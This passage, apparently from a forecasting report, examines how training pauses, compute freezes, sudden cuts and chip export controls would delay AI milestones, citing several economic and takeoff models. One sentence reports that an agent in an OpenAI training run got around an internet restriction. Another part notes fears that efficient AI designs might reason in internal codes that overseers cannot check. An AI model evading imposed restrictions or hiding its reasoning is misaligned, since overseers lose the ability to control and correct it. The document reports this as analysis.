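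The compute model predicts that AI systems will reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 in the trend fit. For 80% success, its prediction is seven years later than the trend fit's. The delay is longer at 80% because AI systems reach a month-long horizon later at that success rate, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For example, if the horizon's growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

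Diminishing returns make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε_C fall with scale, to match the levelling off in their data, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven. They regard their main results as a lower limit on the delay if returns diminish.

The scenario is presented as mainly illustrative, and its dates quickly became outdated. METR's newer time horizons are longer than the seven-month doubling trend predicted. If the reported horizon of about a working week is right and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a month in mid-2027, before the planned slowdown in compute begins. With a faster trend, more milestones arrive before a late slowdown, so the slowdown delays fewer of them.

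The slowdown in this example comes from a company's spending plans, but the model works the same way for one caused by a government. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web tool that turns any path for compute, in FLOP or dollars, into a path for the horizon. An analyst could enter a path with fewer chips after an export control, but the result would still depend on the assumption that better methods come from compute.

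### Does compute drive better methods?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that better methods come from many experiments. According to Epoch AI, hardware could also drive algorithmic progress because some methods may only become worth using once training runs are large enough.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the importance of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that the training efficiency of language models improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements to see how much computing power each one saved. Together, these improvements, including the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformers that nearly all language models now use, saved less than a factor of ten. Adding other researchers' estimates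 for methods they didn't test still gave a factor of less than 100.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a large 2023 training run, about 10^22 FLOP, gave an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a set of better rules published in 2022 for dividing compute between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7.

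In their reconstruction, these two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total efficiency rose by a factor of about 3,360. The two innovations contributed a factor of about 1,300, and mostly small improvements contributed the remaining factor of 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together would have raised efficiency by a factor of only about 20.

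The extrapolation is long, from models trained with around 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP to models trained with 10^22. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two scaling curves by 25% in either direction, keeping the predicted error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two innovations still accounted for most of the progress across that range. The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and it stops at 2023.

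Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think that algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did, so s could be close to 1 even if experiments matter less than Whitfill and colleagues assume. But their findings, if right, also conflict with the product A·C, because a better method would not multiply compute by the same amount at every scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

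capability = min(A, C) · C

Better methods help only while A is smaller than C. If a developer stops increasing training compute, capability can rise only to the level set by C². Under the equation Y = F(A·C), better methods can keep raising capability even when compute stays fixed. A limit on training runs would therefore have a larger long-run effect on capability if methods depend on scale in this way.

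Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train ever larger models. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data would then understate how much progress is possible at fixed compute, which is an example of the Lucas critique.

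In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman cites an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that smaller gain came from the transformer. Tillman argues that this could make a forecaster less optimistic about progress at fixed compute, because the past rate at fixed compute was slower than it looked, or more optimistic, because today's much larger budgets may have opened up methods that nobody could have found or used at 10^18 FLOP.

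Estimated efficiency growth also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the assumed advantage over those stays at a factor of two. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress, such as the 3.5 times a year that Whitfill and colleagues derive from time horizons, can't be applied directly to a forecast with capped compute. Their 95% interval for the rate, converted to yearly factors, runs from about 2 to about 37.

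### Can research labour replace compute?

Even if researchers need experiments, they might make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on smaller models first. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and firms can replace one with the other fairly easily. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much of the other a firm has.

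Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper compared with staff over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This version gives σ = 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

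Their other version uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest model. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to staff because the largest models have grown so quickly, yet companies have spent a larger share of their research budgets on them. This version gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers would contribute almost nothing without more large experiments.

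The data cannot settle which version is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, although part of the gap may come from how each source defines training. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which may push the second estimate towards zero regardless of how research works.

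Whether research labour and compute are complements or substitutes matters most if AI can do the work of human researchers, because better methods would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and compute are complements, this loop dies out when the number of chips is fixed, unless new ideas become easier to find as methods improve, which they consider implausible. If they are substitutes, progress could accelerate without more chips as long as λ/β is above 1. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is too close to 1 to give confidence either way.

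Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call these findings on substitution inconclusive. They try to avoid the problem by asking how much AI would have to help researchers before progress could accelerate without more staff or compute. Their condition has three parts:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained from better methods) > 1

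The return to research equals λ/β, which they estimate at about 1 because methods and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

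Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, so productivity grew by an average factor of the sixteenth root of four, or about 1.09, per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

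The comparison is sensitive to how fast methods have improved. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of three a year, but they also list a newer estimate of ten a year that covers all stages of training. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. It is therefore plausible that AI progress still depends on growing inputs, but this is too uncertain to base a long-term forecast on.

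Other evidence suggests a bottleneck. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements early on, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human experts kept finding improvements with further work. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour worth a rising amount of compute, though it didn't disclose the share, which may still be small.

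*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when AI can replace human research labour but deliberately excludes shortages of training and experiment compute. It can help explain what AI labour might achieve with enough chips, but not what would happen if a government restricted them.

Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to their model. With labour growing by 1.6 times a year, as OpenAI's staff has, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Faster labour growth weakens the effect further. If AI workers made effective research labour quadruple every year, alongside compute, the same formula would give a reduction of about a third. But AI workers also run on chips, so a chip shortage would reduce their labour too. The formula also assumes an intermediate degree of substitution between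 compute and labour, σ = 1, which rules out a hard bottleneck.

For a better estimate, Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials inside AI companies that vary research teams' labour as well as their compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective but would come from people who allocate both inputs every day.

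### Which compute to count

A compute model also has to specify which compute it counts. Whitfill and colleagues use total research and development compute because it includes both final training runs and experiments. This total works well if a policy cuts both by the same proportion, but it can be very misleading if the policy affects one more than the other.

The table below applies their estimates, an ε_C of 0.454 and a λ/β of 0.95, to a developer that spends 10% of its research and development compute on final runs and 90% on experiments. The doubling times are long-run responses to one year's growth in compute, so they are useful for comparing the two ways of counting but not as forecasts.

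| Growth in compute over a year | Final training runs | Experiments | Doubling time if the model counts them separately | Doubling time if the model uses only the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 4× | 4× | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| Slower growth in both | 2× | 2× | 13.6 months | 13.6 months |
| No growth in final runs | 1× | 4× | 13.9 months | 7.2 months |
| No growth in experiments | 4× | 1× | 13.2 months | 36 months |

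A model that uses only total compute would predict almost no effect from a freeze on the size of final training runs, because those runs are a small share of spending. The version with separate inputs predicts that the horizon would take twice as long to double under the freeze. A forecaster could use the total to evaluate a general chip shortage, but needs separate inputs to evaluate a cap on training runs.

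Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 came later and was more capable. In a model that counts only training compute, this looks like a sudden jump in efficiency. OpenAI's total compute for research and development was still growing, so using the total gives a smoother history. This is a reason to include the compute used for experiments, but it doesn't prove that experiments caused the improvement.

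Reinforcement learning may be part of the explanation. In this later stage of training, a model practises on problems and a computer rewards it for correct answers. Forethought thinks this technique probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. A FLOP used for reinforcement learning may therefore affect capability differently from one used for pretraining, but a single figure for training compute counts both equally. Companies have published little about how performance scales with reinforcement learning compute, and Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute has been scarce since 2024.

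That gap limits what the Llama and Qwen test can support. Developers trained both families mainly by pretraining on text, so an ε_C of 0.45 may not apply to models that get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly below a certain scale, because a model has to solve some problems before there is any success to reward. It also acknowledges that no published study measures this cleanly. If the suspicion is right, a compute cut could reduce capability more than estimates from the older models imply.

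A finished model can often do better when it uses more inference compute, the compute used to run it on a task. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, show the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rising both with compute for reinforcement learning and with compute used on each problem. The model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute a user gives it.

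However, rising inference bills don't necessarily mean that developers are buying capability this way. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the increase. AI systems are completing larger tasks, which would also have cost more for a human to do, and they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second reason involves spending more to extend the time horizon, and it can only go so far before a human becomes cheaper. If much of the recent growth in time horizons came from such spending, a forecaster who attributes it all to training and research would overestimate how much a training cap would slow progress.

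In another essay for Forethought, Tillman argues that inference compute can now raise capability further than it used to. Early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more compute on a task than they had typically used in training. Some newer ones seem to keep improving well past that point, at least in fields such as mathematics where partial progress is easier to recognise. A developer with a capped training budget could then still raise its best results by using more compute on each task, although a shortage of chips would limit this too. A compute model therefore needs a separate inference term, and a forecast of the time horizon needs to state how much compute the AI may use per task.

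## Training pauses and sudden cuts in compute

The long-run formula of Whitfill and colleagues suits a gradual slowdown better than a sudden stop. The AI Futures Project's model handles pauses and deep cuts better because it tracks, at each moment, how much research is under way and how advanced the methods already are.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model splits a developer's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders. Effective compute stands for the capability of the developer's best AI system. The rest of the model describes how capability and experiments together improve the methods.

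As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, reaching 100% at the Automated Coder. People do the remaining tasks. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, so plenty of AI work on some does little to make up for scarce human work on others. Extra coders also get in each other's way, so doubling coding labour counts as only about a 1.4-fold increase.

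Coding labour and experiment compute combine into throughput, the rate at which the developer gets useful experiments done:

throughput = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and L is coding labour adjusted for crowding. α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The central value of ρ is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 + 0.155), or about 0.87. Compute and labour are therefore mild complements in the model, and the elasticity lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates.

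The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort, R. After surveying AI researchers, the modellers set the taste of a researcher in the top 0.1% at 3.7 times that of the median researcher. In the model, AI taste improves as effective compute rises, and AI gradually replaces the researchers it outperforms.

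Research effort improves the methods, A, according to

dA/dt = R·A^(1−b)

This is the law that Whitfill and colleagues use, with R in place of experiment compute alone and with b for the exponent that sets how fast ideas get harder to find. The pace of improvement, p, is the yearly growth rate of A, so

p = R / A^b

Better methods raise effective compute, and the loop starts again. After the Automated Coder, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tracks the arrival of an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, and then of artificial superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations the loop stops before superintelligence, and further progress requires more compute.

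### Freezing compute in 2027 or in 2029

In a forum comment, one of the modellers reported the model's results when training compute and experiment compute stop growing and stay constant. The runs use the parameter settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the model.

| | No freeze | Freeze from the start of 2027 | Freeze from the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
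| Time from the freeze to that milestone, compared with no freeze | – | about 4 times as long | a little under 2 times as long |
| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | 1.3 years | well over 5 years | 4 years |

The two freezes begin two years apart, but one delays the Automated Coder by about nine years and the other by about one. The difference follows from the equation for p. On the day a freeze begins, R and A don't change, so methods improve as fast as they did the day before. The developer loses the extra chips it would have received later, and that loss takes years to build up.

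Interviews and surveys suggested that ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort. A hundredfold increase in coding labour yields about twice the effort, which the modeller raised to three times to allow for other research staff. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold, and the project expects both to slow by 2030. With middle values for these growth rates, compute raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4 a year and staff by about 1.15. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a freeze on compute would leave the remaining 30%.

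The pace of methods then drifts down towards 30% of its old value. Since p = R/A^b, the growth rate of p is the growth rate of R minus b·p. Solving that equation with these numbers gives

p(t) / p(0) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7·e^(−0.14t))

where t is years since the freeze and 0.14 is the natural logarithm of 1.15.

| Years since the freeze | Pace of methods, as a share of the old pace | Average share since the freeze |
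|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 87% |
| 2 | 64% | 78% |
| 5 | 46% | 63% |
| 12 | 35% | 49% |

Over the 12 years from 2027 to 2039, methods improve at about half their old pace on average. Before the freeze, better methods and growth in training compute each accounted for about half of progress. Afterwards only methods contribute, so progress runs at about a quarter of its old speed, which agrees with the simulation.

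If a freeze starts about a year before the milestone, the developer is still in the first rows of the table, where progress on methods has barely slowed. By 2029 the developer would also have six to nine times as much experiment compute as in 2027. The same arithmetic still predicts that progress would be about 2.5 times slower over the first two years, a larger slowdown than the simulation shows for the 2029 freeze. The gap probably arises because the arithmetic leaves out AI coders, which do a large part of the work by then.

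These are single runs with one person's settings and no error range. They also depend on the baseline date, which the project has changed more than once. If the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 without any measure, a freeze in 2029 can't delay it. A minister who wants a freeze to delay that milestone should worry more about starting late than about the exact terms, because in these runs starting two years later shortens the delay by about eight years.

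### A tenfold cut

A government could also take compute away by seizing chips or shutting down data centres, and a war or an accident could do the same. In July 2026 a member of the modelling team estimated what would happen if a developer lost 90% of its research and development compute overnight.

The study compares two developers that have just reached the same capability and get no more chips afterwards. One keeps all its compute, while the other loses 90%, cut proportionally from training, experiments and AI researchers. In the median case, the second developer takes about six times as long to reach the next milestones, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown would be larger compared with a developer that kept adding chips.

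The AI Futures Model needed a change before it could forecast the effects of a pause or sudden cut in compute. Like Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, it calculates effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by current efficiency. A cut reduces the compute a developer can use each year but not the total already used, and the formula has no term for yearly compute. An analyst has to represent the cut some other way, and both of the obvious ways give wrong results.

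Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training compute with methods whose efficiency is 1, and has been using another 100 units a year. A cut reduces its yearly use to 10 units. On the same day, its methods become three times as efficient, and their efficiency stays at that level for the year.

| Treatment of the cut | Calculation | Effective compute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the stock by ten as well | (10 + 10) × 3 | 60 |
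| Keep the stock and apply the new methods to all of it | (100 + 10) × 3 | 330 |
| Apply the new methods only to new spending | 100 + 10 × 3 | 130 |

Dividing the stock by ten wrongly implies that the developer loses capability at the cut, when it keeps its best model and can go on improving it. Keeping the whole stock overstates later progress, because new methods then raise the value of compute the developer spent years earlier, even without a new training run to put them into practice. Modeled capability keeps growing almost as fast as methods do, and the cut appears to slow progress by about half or less.

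The study replaces the product with a flow equation:

dQ/dt = T·A

Q is effective compute, T is the training compute used per year, and A is again the efficiency of the methods. Q weights each FLOP by the value of A on the day the developer uses it. The old formula's flaw matters much less for a freeze, because yearly training compute stays at the same level.

The size of the slowdown follows from the two equations. The growth rate of capability is

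g = T·A / Q

and, when T is constant, the growth rate of g is p − g. So g rises when methods are improving faster than capability, and falls when they are improving more slowly. Let k be the factor by which the cut reduces compute, and n the factor by which it reduces research effort. On the day of the cut, g falls by a factor of k while p falls only by n, which is smaller. Methods now grow faster than capability, so g climbs back until it roughly equals p.

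At that point the two developers can be compared at the same capability Q. Let A be the efficiency of the methods of the developer that kept its chips, A′ the efficiency of the other's, and N the slowdown, which is the ratio of their growth rates. The law for methods gives

N = (R / A^b) / ((R/n) / A′^b) = n·(A′/A)^b

Because g equals p for both developers, N is also the ratio of their values of T·A/Q:

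N = (T·A/Q) / ((T/k)·A′/Q) = k·A/A′

The last equation rearranges to A′/A = k/N. Putting that into the one before it gives N = n·(k/N)^b, so N^(1+b) = n·k^b, and

N = (n·k^b)^(1/(1+b))

If ideas do not get harder to find, b is 0 and N equals n, so the slowdown comes only from the loss of research effort. As b becomes very large, N approaches k, because methods hardly improve however long the developer works on them, and capability depends almost entirely on how much compute the developer can use.

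With n = 2.5, k = 10 and an illustrative b of 1.7, k^b is about 50, n·k^b is about 125, and N is about 6. Progress is ten times slower on the first day and recovers to about six times slower. By then, the developer that lost its chips has methods about 1.7 (10/6) times as efficient as its rival had at the same capability. It used the extra time to find these methods, which make up for some of the missing FLOP.

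With n held at 2.5, the slowdown would be 3.5 if b were about 0.3, 5 if b were 1, and 8 if b were 5. The study's interval covers a wide range of beliefs about how fast ideas run out. The study attributes most of the uncertainty to the current rate of progress in methods. The faster methods have improved for a given growth in research effort, the smaller b must be and the smaller the slowdown. The value of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for λ/β provides a rough check. Ten times the compute for 2.5 times the effort corresponds to λ of about 0.4, so b would be about 0.42 and the slowdown N about 3.8. This estimate is near the bottom of the interval, but it leaves out staff growth, which would raise b.

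The study probably understates the slowdown in one respect, because its flow equation treats all of AI development as a single endless training run. Developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, and rebuilding the stock with a tenth of the flow would be very slow. The study also assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same proportion across the tenfold range, and the estimate of that response came from polling AI researchers. The size of the slowdown doesn't depend much on when the cut comes. With median settings, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6 across capability levels, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder.

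The delay in years depends on when the cut comes, because it equals the remaining time multiplied by N − 1, where N is the slowdown factor. If a developer with frozen compute were a year from superintelligence, a sixfold slowdown would add five years, and if it were two months away, the same slowdown would add ten months. In a calculation that nobody appears to have checked, a forum user applied the project's equations to a 90% cut combined with an attack on chip supply and found the same pattern, with a delay of about 7.5 years for an early strike and six months for a late one.

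### Can progress continue without more chips?

Under a permanent freeze, Whitfill's basic model and the AI Futures Model give different long-run predictions. In the basic model, only experiment compute improves methods, so their percentage growth falls towards zero. With β = 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

In the AI Futures Model, research effort can keep growing after a compute freeze because the developer can hire more people, AI can do more of the coding, and research taste can improve. The rate at which methods improve then settles at the growth rate of R divided by b, which is lower than before the freeze but above zero. The two models therefore differ in how they treat research labour. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model as a partial substitute for compute, steady growth also continues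 after a freeze.

Coding labour can't sustain that growth forever if it complements compute. When ρ is negative in the throughput formula, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows, and throughput approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ)·K. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on compute and labour, the formula gives a similar ceiling of 0.5^(−5) = 32. The AI Futures Model estimates a ceiling of about 15-fold from coding labour, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

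Compute does not cap research taste in this way, because taste multiplies throughput. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than b doublings of taste, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. One author's settings give this a 38% chance. A forecast for a freeze of ten years or more therefore depends largely on AI's research taste, and the modellers say that very little data links taste to algorithmic progress. If taste improved that quickly, the 2039 date would be much too late.

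The choice between the models matters less for a freeze of a year or two, because methods keep improving in both and neither the ceiling on labour nor the slow fading of ideas has had time to take much effect.

### When the pause ends

Most pauses that governments and laboratories discuss are temporary, and chip factories may keep running in the meantime. Developers would then end a pause with many more chips than they had at the start, a situation forecasters call a compute overhang.

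The flow equation shows how much of the delay an overhang would undo. Suppose that yearly training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, and that a government stops all training for one year. The table gives the developer's lag behind where it would have been without the pause.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Lag when training resumes | Lag six months later | Lag in the long run |
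|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 12 months | 2 months | none |
| Chips only | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| Neither | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If experiments and chip deliveries continue during a one-year training pause, the developer restarts with nine times the effective training power it had and quickly makes up the lost year. If research also stops but chip deliveries continue, the developer permanently loses about six months, or less if the extra chips help researchers catch up on methods. The pause causes a lasting one-year delay only if chip growth stops as well.

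In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, chips keep accumulating, the United States and China act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Countries declare their chips and halt new training runs, and training resumes under an international regime after long negotiations. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the regime bans any it considers too dangerous to use. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

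The scenario restricts methods much more than hardware. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 25% to 100% a year until 2040. The authors want AI to become more capable mainly through bigger models, because these can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient designs might reason in internal codes that nobody can check. They also doubt that a complete pause would last, and fear that secret projects would eventually overtake it.

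In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer but criticises Plan A. Under the plan, compute would be about 100 times higher by 2033 and another 100 times higher by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

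Reversing the tenfold cut produces a result close to the factor of five, so the study's interval gives some idea of how uncertain these figures are.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A one-year explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 column extrapolates an estimate for a tenfold change to a ten-thousandfold change. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some research steps must happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week to show results, more chips don't shorten it, and compressing a year of research into a day would require avoiding almost every such step at once. This objection seems right for the 2040 figure but weakens the 2033 figure less, because an explosion lasting a month or two would still be much faster than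 the one the pause was meant to prevent.

Algorithmic methods also accumulate during such a pause. A company that broke the deal could immediately use algorithms that the regime had studied and banned. Even without new research, more chips would make existing methods more valuable, because many of them save more compute at larger scale. Forethought considers this moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute won't work.

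The scenario deals with the overhang by having the chips built under the deal destroyed if the deal breaks down. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this reversibility among the plan's four principles. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular signals from the other. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points to this arrangement as the plan's response to Davidson.

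Davidson mainly doubts whether either country would give up its data centres if the deal failed. If the United States broke the deal, China could only retaliate by giving up its own data centres too. Both countries would keep the older chips they had put into storage, and the United States has more of these. He estimates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, so China might prefer to race. A forecaster who assumes that the chips disappear when the deal fails should therefore give that step a probability, which could reasonably be well below one.

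Davidson leans towards the opposite kind of pause, at least at first, which would ban new chips and chip factories and let capability grow slowly through better methods. A regime could later lift the hardware ban, but it would find it very hard to scrap chips that companies had already built. The drawback is that secret projects can acquire leaked methods more easily than data centres.

A Lightcone staff member, whose organisation helped produce the scenario, also prefers restrictions on compute supply and thinks they could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The 2027 freeze partly supports the lower end of that range. It moves the Automated Coder to 2039 and lengthens the last stage to more than five years, so superintelligence would arrive after 2044, at least 13 years later than in the baseline. But that run assumes the freeze begins in 2027, holds everywhere and never ends.

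### The short pauses of 2026

Laboratories have now tried small pauses in training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it described delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would suspend other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction.

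The effect of a two-week pause would be hard to detect in capability scores, even with a perfect comparison of many models. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week delay lowers the horizon by about 8%, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of about 12.

The pauses also provide little evidence about the effects of the tenfold cut or a freeze, because the companies restricted what their chips could do and did not announce that they had given any up. Chips that stop doing one kind of training can still run experiments or serve customers. The pauses cannot be used to estimate n, the loss of research effort when compute falls, and they were too short to show how quickly ideas get harder to find. The companies paused after security incidents involving their strongest models, so comparing these companies with developers that did not pause would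 partly measure how capable those models already were.

OpenAI's delayed run could still provide evidence about catching up, because OpenAI knows when the run was due to finish and when it did. If that run and the next one both ended about two weeks late, the pause set training back by roughly its own length. If staff used the time to improve the methods and the following model arrived on schedule, they made up most of the delay, as in the first row of the table of one-year pauses. OpenAI could also publish what share of the paused chips went to experiments. Forecasters could then see which row of the table a longer pause is likely to resemble, which would matter more for their estimates than the benchmark scores of the next few models.

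## Export controls and chip supply shocks

An export control affects AI models through the decisions of several parties, whereas a laboratory that pauses training decides for itself which of its chips stop and when they restart. The exporting government allows some number of chips, and then manufacturers, foreign officials and buyers determine how many arrive. Buyers add these chips to the ones they already own or rent, and divide the total among training, experiments and serving users. A forecaster who predicts capability directly from the number of licensed chips skips most of these steps. Nvidia's attempt to sell its H200 chip in China shows how they can go wrong.

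### From a licence to a working chip

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, a month after President Trump decided to allow H200 sales, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. It also reports that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

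IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think tank brief, puts that cap at about 890,000 chips. It estimates that exports at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a larger flow of three million H200s in 2026. China would then acquire more computing power that year than its own factories could make in any single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

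The two estimates use very different baselines. If 890,000 chips add 250%, the IAPS baseline is worth about 356,000 H200s. McGuire estimates that three million H200s equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026. On his highest assumptions, which he chose so as not to exaggerate the effect of exports, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce about 4% of Nvidia's total, or about 1.3 million H200s. The IAPS baseline also looks too small to cover every AI chip in Chinese data centres. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million of Huawei's two-die Ascend 910C chips. The IAPS baseline is probably one year's new supply, so the 250% would overstate the growth of the whole stock.

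Beijing then imposed its own limits on imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese licences came in August 2026, and that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes the situation in early November, citing unnamed sources.

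| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's export scenario for 2026 | 3,000,000 |
| American cap, as IAPS estimates it | about 890,000 |
| American allowance for each approved buyer | up to 100,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve | possibly under 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

The US government had approved ten buyers. If each had received 10,000 chips, the total would have been 100,000, about a ninth of the cap and a thirtieth of the number in McGuire's scenario.

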